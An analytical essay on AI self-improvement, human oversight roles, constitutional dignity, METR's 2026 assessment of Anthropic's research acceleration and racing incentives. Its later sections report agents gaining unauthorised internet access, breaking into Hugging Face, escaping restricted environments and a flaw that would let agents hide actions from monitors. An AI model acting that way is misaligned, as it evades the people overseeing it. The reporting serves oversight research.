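# Human control and human roles under fast AI self-improvement, and what constitutional human dignity requires

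## Self-improving AI, human roles and dignity as a constitutional value

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. AI companies already use their own systems to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. Theorists call the loop an intelligence explosion if it becomes strong enough to keep accelerating, so that years of progress happen in months. People might then keep approving new systems without the time or knowledge to judge them. This raises the practical question of whether people can keep control of what AI systems do, and the legal question of whether constitutions that protect human dignity limit how far anyone may hand decisions to machines.

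### From Good's machine to an AI that builds its successor

The idea of runaway self-improvement in machines dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use. He still thought human survival depended on building the first one early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation.

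*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) restates Good's argument as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. An AI may create the next one by improving its own files or by building an entirely new system. Progress along the chain need not accelerate, and it can slow even as the machines get better if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

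Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, express the condition for acceleration in terms of r, the returns to research effort. This is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so a gain in efficiency is also a gain in research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1 and keeps its pace if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the one before.

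Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited data and a simplified model, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this acceleration. An intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but nobody has yet shown that one would happen.

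In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) thought that Good had described runaway self-improvement but had not followed it to its worst consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that confinement would work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his captors could surely, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He did not expect a ban to help either, because every advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first.

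The prisoner story assumes that the machine wants to get out and that people will act on its advice, but Vinge gave no independent reason to accept either assumption. Confinement has nonetheless failed with AI far less than a million times faster than humans. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to work on cyber evaluations in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board and obtained unauthorised internet access. Vinge's claim about competition is a prediction about governments and firms, and unlike the prisoner story, it can be tested.

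In 1993 Vinge also distinguished machines that think for themselves from intelligence amplification, meaning tools that make people more capable. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted decision-support programs in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He thought amplification was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, but he did not offer it as a safe alternative to autonomous machines.

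Leading companies define recursive self-improvement differently, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?*, an Associated Press article published by Fortune in 2026. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that the process has gone on for years in a modest sense, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that the company has not reached that point.

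More AI involvement is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A better test, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is whether the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity to make further ones. The loop may include people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. According to the paper, anyone who claims autonomy should specify how much human involvement remains and where.

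To describe partial automation, the research organisation Epoch AI has rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate them. Using this scale, Anthropic classed about a quarter of its own research in August 2026 as work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. This is still short of an AI building its successor alone. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition does not require the person who approves the work to understand it.

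### Keeping a role and losing control

Human control is people's practical power to set, change and halt what AI systems do. A person can have the formal right to do this without having the power. The difference is clearest when we separate four roles that people have alongside machines: doing the work, checking it, setting its aims, and stopping it.

Carrying out the work is the first role that people are losing inside AI companies. Once AI code is as good as human code, Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude produces it. Chan and colleagues calculate that a leading developer, which now employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if expert-level AI researchers cost no more to run than today's systems. Anthropic still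 sees people as better than its models at setting aims, which includes choosing the problems that matter and the results to trust, but it sees the gap narrowing. Alan Turing was already considering the off switch as a way to stop machines in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him on keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

People can keep each of these roles as a job after losing the power that came with it. Suppose a school buys a program that marks essays, and the head of English, who used to mark them herself, now approves its marks. In the first term she reads every essay and changes a few of the marks. The program does well, so the school gives her four times as many classes to sign off, and she begins to read only the essays whose marks look odd. After two years she has lost her feel for the standard. She could still refuse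 to sign, but the school has let the other markers go and the universities want the grades by Friday. Officially, she still checks the marks, decides the marking scheme and can halt the process, but she probably wouldn't notice a systematic fault in the program unless someone else, such as a parent, told her about it.

Institutions have already faced parts of this problem. In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen describes the predictive algorithms that replaced examinations during the Covid-19 pandemic and produced anomalous and unfair grades. She also discusses American judges who consult a risk score before granting bail. The judge still makes the decision, but people who work with machines tend to prefer the machine's answer to their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted such scores as a replacement for cash bail,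 withdrew its support because it concluded that they perpetuate racial inequities.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They expect the volume of such work to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces anything that experts could not in principle follow. Lost practice makes the problem worse, and they cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging as they learned a new programming library. Learning a library is a much smaller task than directing a research programme, so the experiments make a wider loss of skill plausible but don't establish it. Chan and colleagues fear the same combination across the whole industry, with people who are less involved in AI research losing both the opportunity to notice faults and the expertise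 to correct them.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly for understanding. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without AI help, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could. They would not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. The proposal is new and its effect is unproven, but it gives "control" a usable meaning in the checking role, which is that somebody on the team can say what the machine did and why they accepted it.

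### What it means for a constitution to make the person a value

Human dignity in constitutional law is the equal worth of every person. *Human Dignity and Quantified Self* (di Carpegna Brivio, 2026) traces the idea from the Church Fathers, for whom all people were equal as images of God, to Immanuel Kant, who found an inherent value in every human being. Kant's best-known formula, on which Ulgen also builds, forbids treating humanity merely as a means and not also as an end. After the Second World War, drafters wrote dignity into many constitutions in response to regimes that had denied some people any worth. Lawyers still disagree about what dignity means, and di Carpegna Brivio reports at least four readings, including a ban on distinctions between human beings and a right to dignified treatment.

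When a constitution makes the person a value, that value guides how judges and officials interpret all the other provisions, including those that give powers to the state. Whether an individual can also bring a court case based on that value depends on the constitution's wording and how courts have interpreted it.

| Provision | Core content |
|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Art. 1(1) | Human dignity is inviolable; all state authority has a duty to respect and protect it |
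| German Basic Law, Art. 79(3) | No amendment may affect the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20 |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Art. 1 | Human dignity is inviolable and demands both respect and protection |
| Italian Constitution, Art. 2 | The Republic recognises and guarantees the inviolable rights of the person, alone and in social groups, and requires duties of solidarity |
| Ukrainian Constitution, Art. 3 | The human being, with his or her life, health, honour, dignity, inviolability and security, is the highest social value |
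| US Constitution, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments | No deprivation of life, liberty or property without due process of law |

The German constitution begins with dignity in Article 1(1), and Article 79(3) protects that principle even from the two-thirds majorities in both chambers that can amend most of the rest. German courts apply the dignity principle through the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. The EU Charter's wording on dignity is almost the same, but the Charter applies more narrowly because, under Article 51, it binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law.

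Article 2 of the Italian constitution does not use the word "dignity", but Article 3 recognises equal social dignity, Article 36 requires pay sufficient for a free and dignified life, and Article 41 forbids private enterprise to harm human dignity. Di Carpegna Brivio concludes from this that Italian dignity limits private power as well as the state. The Ukrainian constitution comes closest to calling the person a value outright, and it ranks that value highest. Its Article 3 also makes the state answerable to the individual. Article 28 separately grants an enforceable right to respect for one's dignity, which the state may not restrict even under martial law, according to Article 64.

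The US Constitution has no dignity clause. Supreme Court justices have used the word, as in *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), a case on cruel and unusual punishment, but a claimant must still rely on another provision, often due process. Courts ask whether the government has taken someone's life, liberty or property and whether its procedure was fair, and they protect certain liberties more strongly whatever the procedure. An American who lost a benefit because of a computer's output would therefore complain about the lack of notice, reasons or a hearing. No provision obviously covers the objection that a machine made the decision at all.

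These provisions protect the dignity of persons. None of them mentions machines or promises humanity control over its technology. Di Carpegna Brivio argues that algorithmic profiling already threatens dignity, because it treats a unique person as a member of a statistical class and fits that person's opportunities to the class. Insurers sorted people into classes long before computers, so the argument also needs a test for which kinds of sorting are wrong. Ulgen's test is whether a technology respects people as agents who can reason, judge and choose. She notes the objection that basing dignity on rational capacity seems to leave out young children and people with severe mental disabilities. The constitutional texts avoid this problem because they don't make dignity depend on rational capacity.

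The wording of a dignity clause fits runaway AI self-improvement less well than it fits a risk score used in bail decisions, because the runaway would single nobody out and private companies would start it. Anyone who wants to bring it under such a clause has to argue what kind of duty the clause creates, and for whom.

### Kinds of duty, and three questions for the cases

A duty not to harm restrains the state's own conduct. For example, the police may not beat a prisoner. A protective duty obliges the state to guard people against harm by others, so the police may have to step in when a man threatens his neighbour. The German text contains both duties in the words "respect" and "protect". In a 1975 judgment on abortion, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must protect unborn life against interference by others, relying on the right to life together with Article 1(1). A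 protective duty is usually looser than a ban, because there are many ways to protect someone and courts leave much of the choice to parliament.

The US Supreme Court took the opposite course in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County social workers had left a small boy with his father despite repeated reports that the father was beating him, and a final beating caused permanent brain damage. The Court held that the due process clause limits what the state may do but does not generally oblige it to protect people from private violence. On that reading, a government does not breach the clause by failing to regulate a dangerous AI laboratory.

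Constitutional rights primarily bind public authorities. They apply to companies mainly through statutes, and in Germany also through civil courts, which have had to interpret private law in the light of basic rights since the Constitutional Court's *Lüth* judgment of 1958. Article 41 of the Italian Constitution is unusual in naming private enterprise. Since companies build the most advanced AI systems, a dignity clause that binds only the state may govern how a tax office uses such a system but not how a company develops it, unless a duty to protect dignity obliges parliament to legislate.

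Rights also differ in what can defeat them. Most rights can be weighed against other interests, but an absolute right cannot. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), on the withdrawal of disability benefits without a prior hearing, the US Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error together with the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. The German constitution contains both kinds of right. Under Article 2(2), a statute may authorise interference even with life, while Article 1(1) allows no interference with dignity for any purpose. Sceptics can fairly object that, in hard cases, judges still weigh interests when they decide whether a treatment counts as a violation. The rule still constrains the government, because once a court has found a violation, the government cannot justify the measure by the lives or money it saves.

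These distinctions yield three questions about any ruling, statute or treaty proposal that would limit machines or a dangerous technology. The first is whom it binds: the state as user of the technology, the state as protector, or the company that builds or operates it. The second is what it forbids, which may be a particular treatment of a person, a decision that no human meaningfully takes, or a whole technology before it has harmed anyone. The third is whether the protection can be outweighed, and if so by what. This matters because a protection that can be outweighed will be hardest to maintain where handing the decision to a machine promises the greatest gain.

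## Anthropic in 2026: how far AI speeds up its own development

Outsiders can rarely tell how fast an AI company is improving its models, because the newest models and the research records stay inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic opened some of its records to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much faster the company's research and development (R&D) now moves and how much of the gain comes from AI.

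### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they had access to data on training, computing power and the results of models that Anthropic had not yet released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

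The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. thezvi concedes that someone could still argue for that view from the public models alone.

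Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any removal. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

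His second reason has some merit, because rivals who copied the methods would add to the risk that METR was studying. But it applies most strongly to the most informative evidence, so a company could always use it to withhold what critics most need. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on ambiguous evidence they cannot see.

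### What each estimate measures

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press) explains that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade. Much research is messier, and METR accepts that progress on messy work may be slower.

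| Figure | What it measures | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) | METR's overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | Readers cannot see most of the key evidence |
| 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, against the earlier rate | Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x |
| 1.4x | The speed-up on the index when METR includes models from all developers | METR has two explanations for the gap between this and 1.9x |
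| About 80% | Share of the current speed-up that METR attributes to AI | METR offers it as a guess |
| About 12x | Staff members' own estimates of their productivity gain | Informal polls, answered with little effort |

The 1.9x figure comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR gives two possible reasons why the speed-up falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate the progress it was already making, which would make the 1.9x too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the pooled figure the less reliable of the two. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

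The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version fits the data quite well with a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The exercise was informal and covered few models. Still, a jump and a steeper slope have different consequences, because a company gets the benefit of a jump only once.

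METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, but this is a guess, because there is no Anthropic without Claude to compare against. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the guess is exactly right, AI supplies nearly ten months of the extra year of progress Anthropic now makes each year, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

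The most striking but weakest evidence comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence because individual productivity gains don't measure how much the whole company speeds up.

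METR already had reasons for its suspicion. In its May survey on AI use, people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work (METR, 2026). The two can differ because someone may write three analyses in the time one used to take, when only the first was worth having. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken at face value, the claim would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work per hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The post describes this as very unlikely.

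Counting code avoids the problem of asking people, but it has its own faults. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues from the eightfold figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate depends mostly on the quality of the new code, which counting lines doesn't measure.

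### What people at Anthropic still do

METR found that people run the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. Fully autonomous AI contributions play a small part, but METR sees signs that their role will soon grow. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's internal R&D Automation Index gives a similar picture. Claude led a quarter of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, and there is no common method yet for outsiders to compare its index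 with another company's.

Of the four human roles, people at Anthropic share the work itself with machines but still set the aims and make the final check. Most of the checking before that is automatic. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program examined every action before it took effect and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A second program reviewed the records afterwards and flagged one or two transcripts in a thousand. About fifty urgent cases a week reached a human reviewer.

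People could not do this work by hand. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, and if a person spent ten seconds on each, it would take about 17,000 full-time reviewers. At this scale machines have to do some of the filtering, so what the reviewers know about the agents' actions depends on whether the filters pick out the right fifty cases.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

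Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Such acceleration can happen while people still take part in every project. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before machines did all of it.

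In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic still rated the danger from automated R&D as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. The public version of the report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

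METR also read the private version and published a second report in November on how it differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's findings. Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall acceleration above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

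Nobody can measure research progress finely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public sentence was arithmetically defensible. But readers would have thought the company was further from a doubling than its own staff believed.

Anthropic returned to the subject in an amended filing for its share offering, since a company must describe its business risks to investors before selling shares to the American public. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic disclosed that future models may soon cross that threshold. It had not found that any current model had done so, but was still evaluating the data. It warned that development could outpace its ability to build and test safety measures. It also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly and might miss one again.

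Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly over words, because there is no agreed measure of "dramatic". It also shows a weakness in the arrangement, since Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the data and decides when it has crossed. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where it stands against the policy.

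The admission about noticing late matters for human control because people need to know how fast a process is going before they can decide to slow it down. Here, the people best placed to know underestimated the speed, at least for a time.

### When the loop sustains itself

A company can work twice as fast with AI without having started an intelligence explosion. Better tools have sped up research before, and the gain levelled off once everybody had them. Whether it levels off this time depends on two opposing forces, and a formula from the economics of growth keeps them apart:

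growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, or roughly how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. R is the research effort to improve it, and c is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because different teams often try the same idea. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as software improves.

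If AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so every doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling arrives a little sooner. If the first doubling takes six months, ten take about three years and nine months. If λ is instead 0.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.93, and ten doublings from the same start take seven years. The ratio λ/β is the r in Chan, Winter and colleagues' work on the returns to research effort. It is 1.2 in the first case, which is the bottom of the range they cite, and 0.8 in the second.

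The slower case also carries risks. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, whether they take four years or seven. The slower pace only gives the people in charge more time between doublings.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed, so doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies R by only about 1.4, which is half a doubling. The growth rate is then multiplied by 2^(0.5λ−β) at each doubling of S. Even with λ = 0.6, this factor is only about 0.87, so the growth rate, which was rising before, now falls by about 13% at each doubling. If extra researchers could do nothing without extra chips, R would stop rising and the growth rate would fall by about 29% at each doubling.

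More efficient software eases the shortage by getting more experiments out of each chip, and companies keep buying chips. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars. But progress that depends on new data centres can go no faster than people can build and power them, which takes far longer than copying software.

The formula also shows that the twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right, because a very large gain in labour can produce only a modest gain in progress. If AI made Anthropic's researchers twelve times as productive and chips stayed fixed, as in the example above, R would rise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. With λ = 0.6, the pace of progress would then rise by a factor of 3.5^0.6, or about 2.1. These exponents are only illustrative, and the calculation doesn't test whether the staff's estimates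 are accurate.

### The dispute over what the doubling means

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others that warned about AI speeding up its own development. After METR's report, Thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle.

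METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data large enough to stop further progress over the next twelve months. It says that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so outsiders cannot judge how much that uncertainty matters.

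Tom Davidson, who studies how AI progress might accelerate, is much more confident after METR's findings that AI will soon do all AI research (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards, because that depends on how strong the feedback is. He considers each link in the feedback separately.

He first considers how much research labour a better model supplies. He sees strong evidence here, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. He is less sure how much that labour can achieve without more chips. A doubled pace is evidence against economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Finally, he considers how much research effort improves models. Part of the recent progress came from AI becoming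 easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This is mild evidence that research effort improves models more than he had thought.

Davidson adds that sceptics who accept that progress has sped up but deny that AI labour caused it must conclude that research itself has become more productive. The argument is sound, but a more productive period may only mean a higher c in the formula. Doubling c doubles the growth rate once and leaves λ and β unchanged, so the gain would fade unless λ was already larger than β.

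The same is true of a one-off gain in labour. With λ = 0.4, an almost sixfold rise in research effort would double the pace of progress, and an observer would measure what METR measured. If AI then took over all the research, each further doubling of S would slow the pace by 7%, and after ten doublings the company would be back at its old pace. One year of data at double the pace is not enough to tell this apart from the start of an explosion. Several years of data could be enough, since in an explosion the pace would have to keep rising while the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

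The writer and investor Ramez Naam raises a different objection. He doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares well-known charts of the length of tasks AI can complete against internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. In that data, the tasks AI completes in real research are far shorter than the charts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had predicted. Naam explains that benchmark designers choose tasks with a clear right answer, while many tasks in daily work don't have one.

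If Naam is right, a higher score would bring less usable labour than Davidson infers, so the strongest link in Davidson's argument is weaker than it looks. METR's caveat about well-specified tasks also suggests this. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

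Yet Naam's evidence does not refute METR's, because research at a company can speed up while AI handles only short tasks, as long as it handles a great many of them and people combine the results. His data are also weak evidence about Anthropic, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The best test of his claim against METR's would be a record of the length of the real tasks that Claude completes at Anthropic and how fast that length is growing.

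### The tenth that people still do

Even if AI self-improvement never becomes explosive, it puts pressure on the people involved. Suppose a research project takes a hundred days, ten of which people must spend choosing the question, judging the result and deciding what to do with it. If AI does the other ninety days' work ten times faster, the project takes nineteen days, a speed-up of a little over 5x. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9x. The total speed-up can never exceed 10x, however fast the AI becomes, because the human work still takes ten days. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

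At today's pace the limit hardly matters, because AI has to do its part only 2.25 times faster to halve the length of the same project. But the incentives change as AI improves. At the start, a manager in a hurry would buy better AI. Once the project takes 10.9 days, the human part takes up more than nine-tenths of that time. Making the AI another ten times faster would then save less than a day, whereas cutting the human part from ten days to five would shorten the project to 5.9 days. The only way left to save much time is to remove people from the work.

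A company can keep the human tenth of the work and still go faster. It can hire more reviewers and run more projects in parallel, although good reviewers take years to train and adding them doesn't shorten any one project. It can also have AI summarise the results so that people decide more quickly, but this saves time by giving them less to examine, and a reviewer who sees only the summary depends on the AI for the facts. The limit on speed holds only if the human part is worth its full ten days, and under pressure someone can always argue for fewer.

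In its October share-offering filing, Anthropic says it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. It is considering a policy change to preserve human control over that work. In thezvi's reading, however, "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, but thezvi finds no sign in the filing that Anthropic would do so alone. A company in that position can keep slow human steps without falling behind only if its competitors keep them too.

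## The attempts of 2026 to slow AI development

In 2026, AI companies, their employees and several governments tried to slow AI development, or at least to let outsiders monitor it. But developers may keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

### Why racing pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B.

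| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can make slowing the better choice. If an inspector catches a racing developer with probability p and fines it F points, the expected penalty is pF, and slowing is better once pF is above 1. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a lone racer gets 2.5 points, less than the 3 it would get by slowing. Against a racing rival, a developer gets 0.5 by racing and 1 by slowing. If the inspector catches one racer in four, the fine must be above 4, and if it catches one in twenty, the fine must be above 20. Large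 fines may be impossible to collect, especially from a developer that has used its secret lead to become very powerful. If a lone racer could start an intelligence explosion and get 10 points instead of 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 7.

Developers choose whether to slow down or race with each new model, so they can punish each other for racing without an inspector. Suppose B slows for as long as A does, but races for good once it notices that A has raced. If A races, it gains a point in the first round and loses a point in every later one. Slowing is the better choice for A if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. If B takes two rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least 71%. Cooperation is therefore harder when developers detect racing late or believe that the next model will settle the contest.

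The table assumes that a developer that races alone comes out ahead despite the danger it creates. A developer that took the danger seriously might value racing alone at only 2.5, since its own mistakes could destroy it too. It would slow if it knew that its rival was slowing, and race otherwise, so it needs good evidence of what its rival is doing rather than a fine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem. They note that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

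### From a dropped pledge to the training pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the table, Anthropic refused to accept a payoff of 1 while a rival got 4. That is understandable for a company that expects to pause alone. But if every developer adopts the same condition, nobody has to stop in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

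Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over the weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants OpenAI's non-profit parent to answer for the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR published its investigation on 26 August.

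On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter could not bind their employers, but in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his own appeal nearly the same title.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

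OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

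On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

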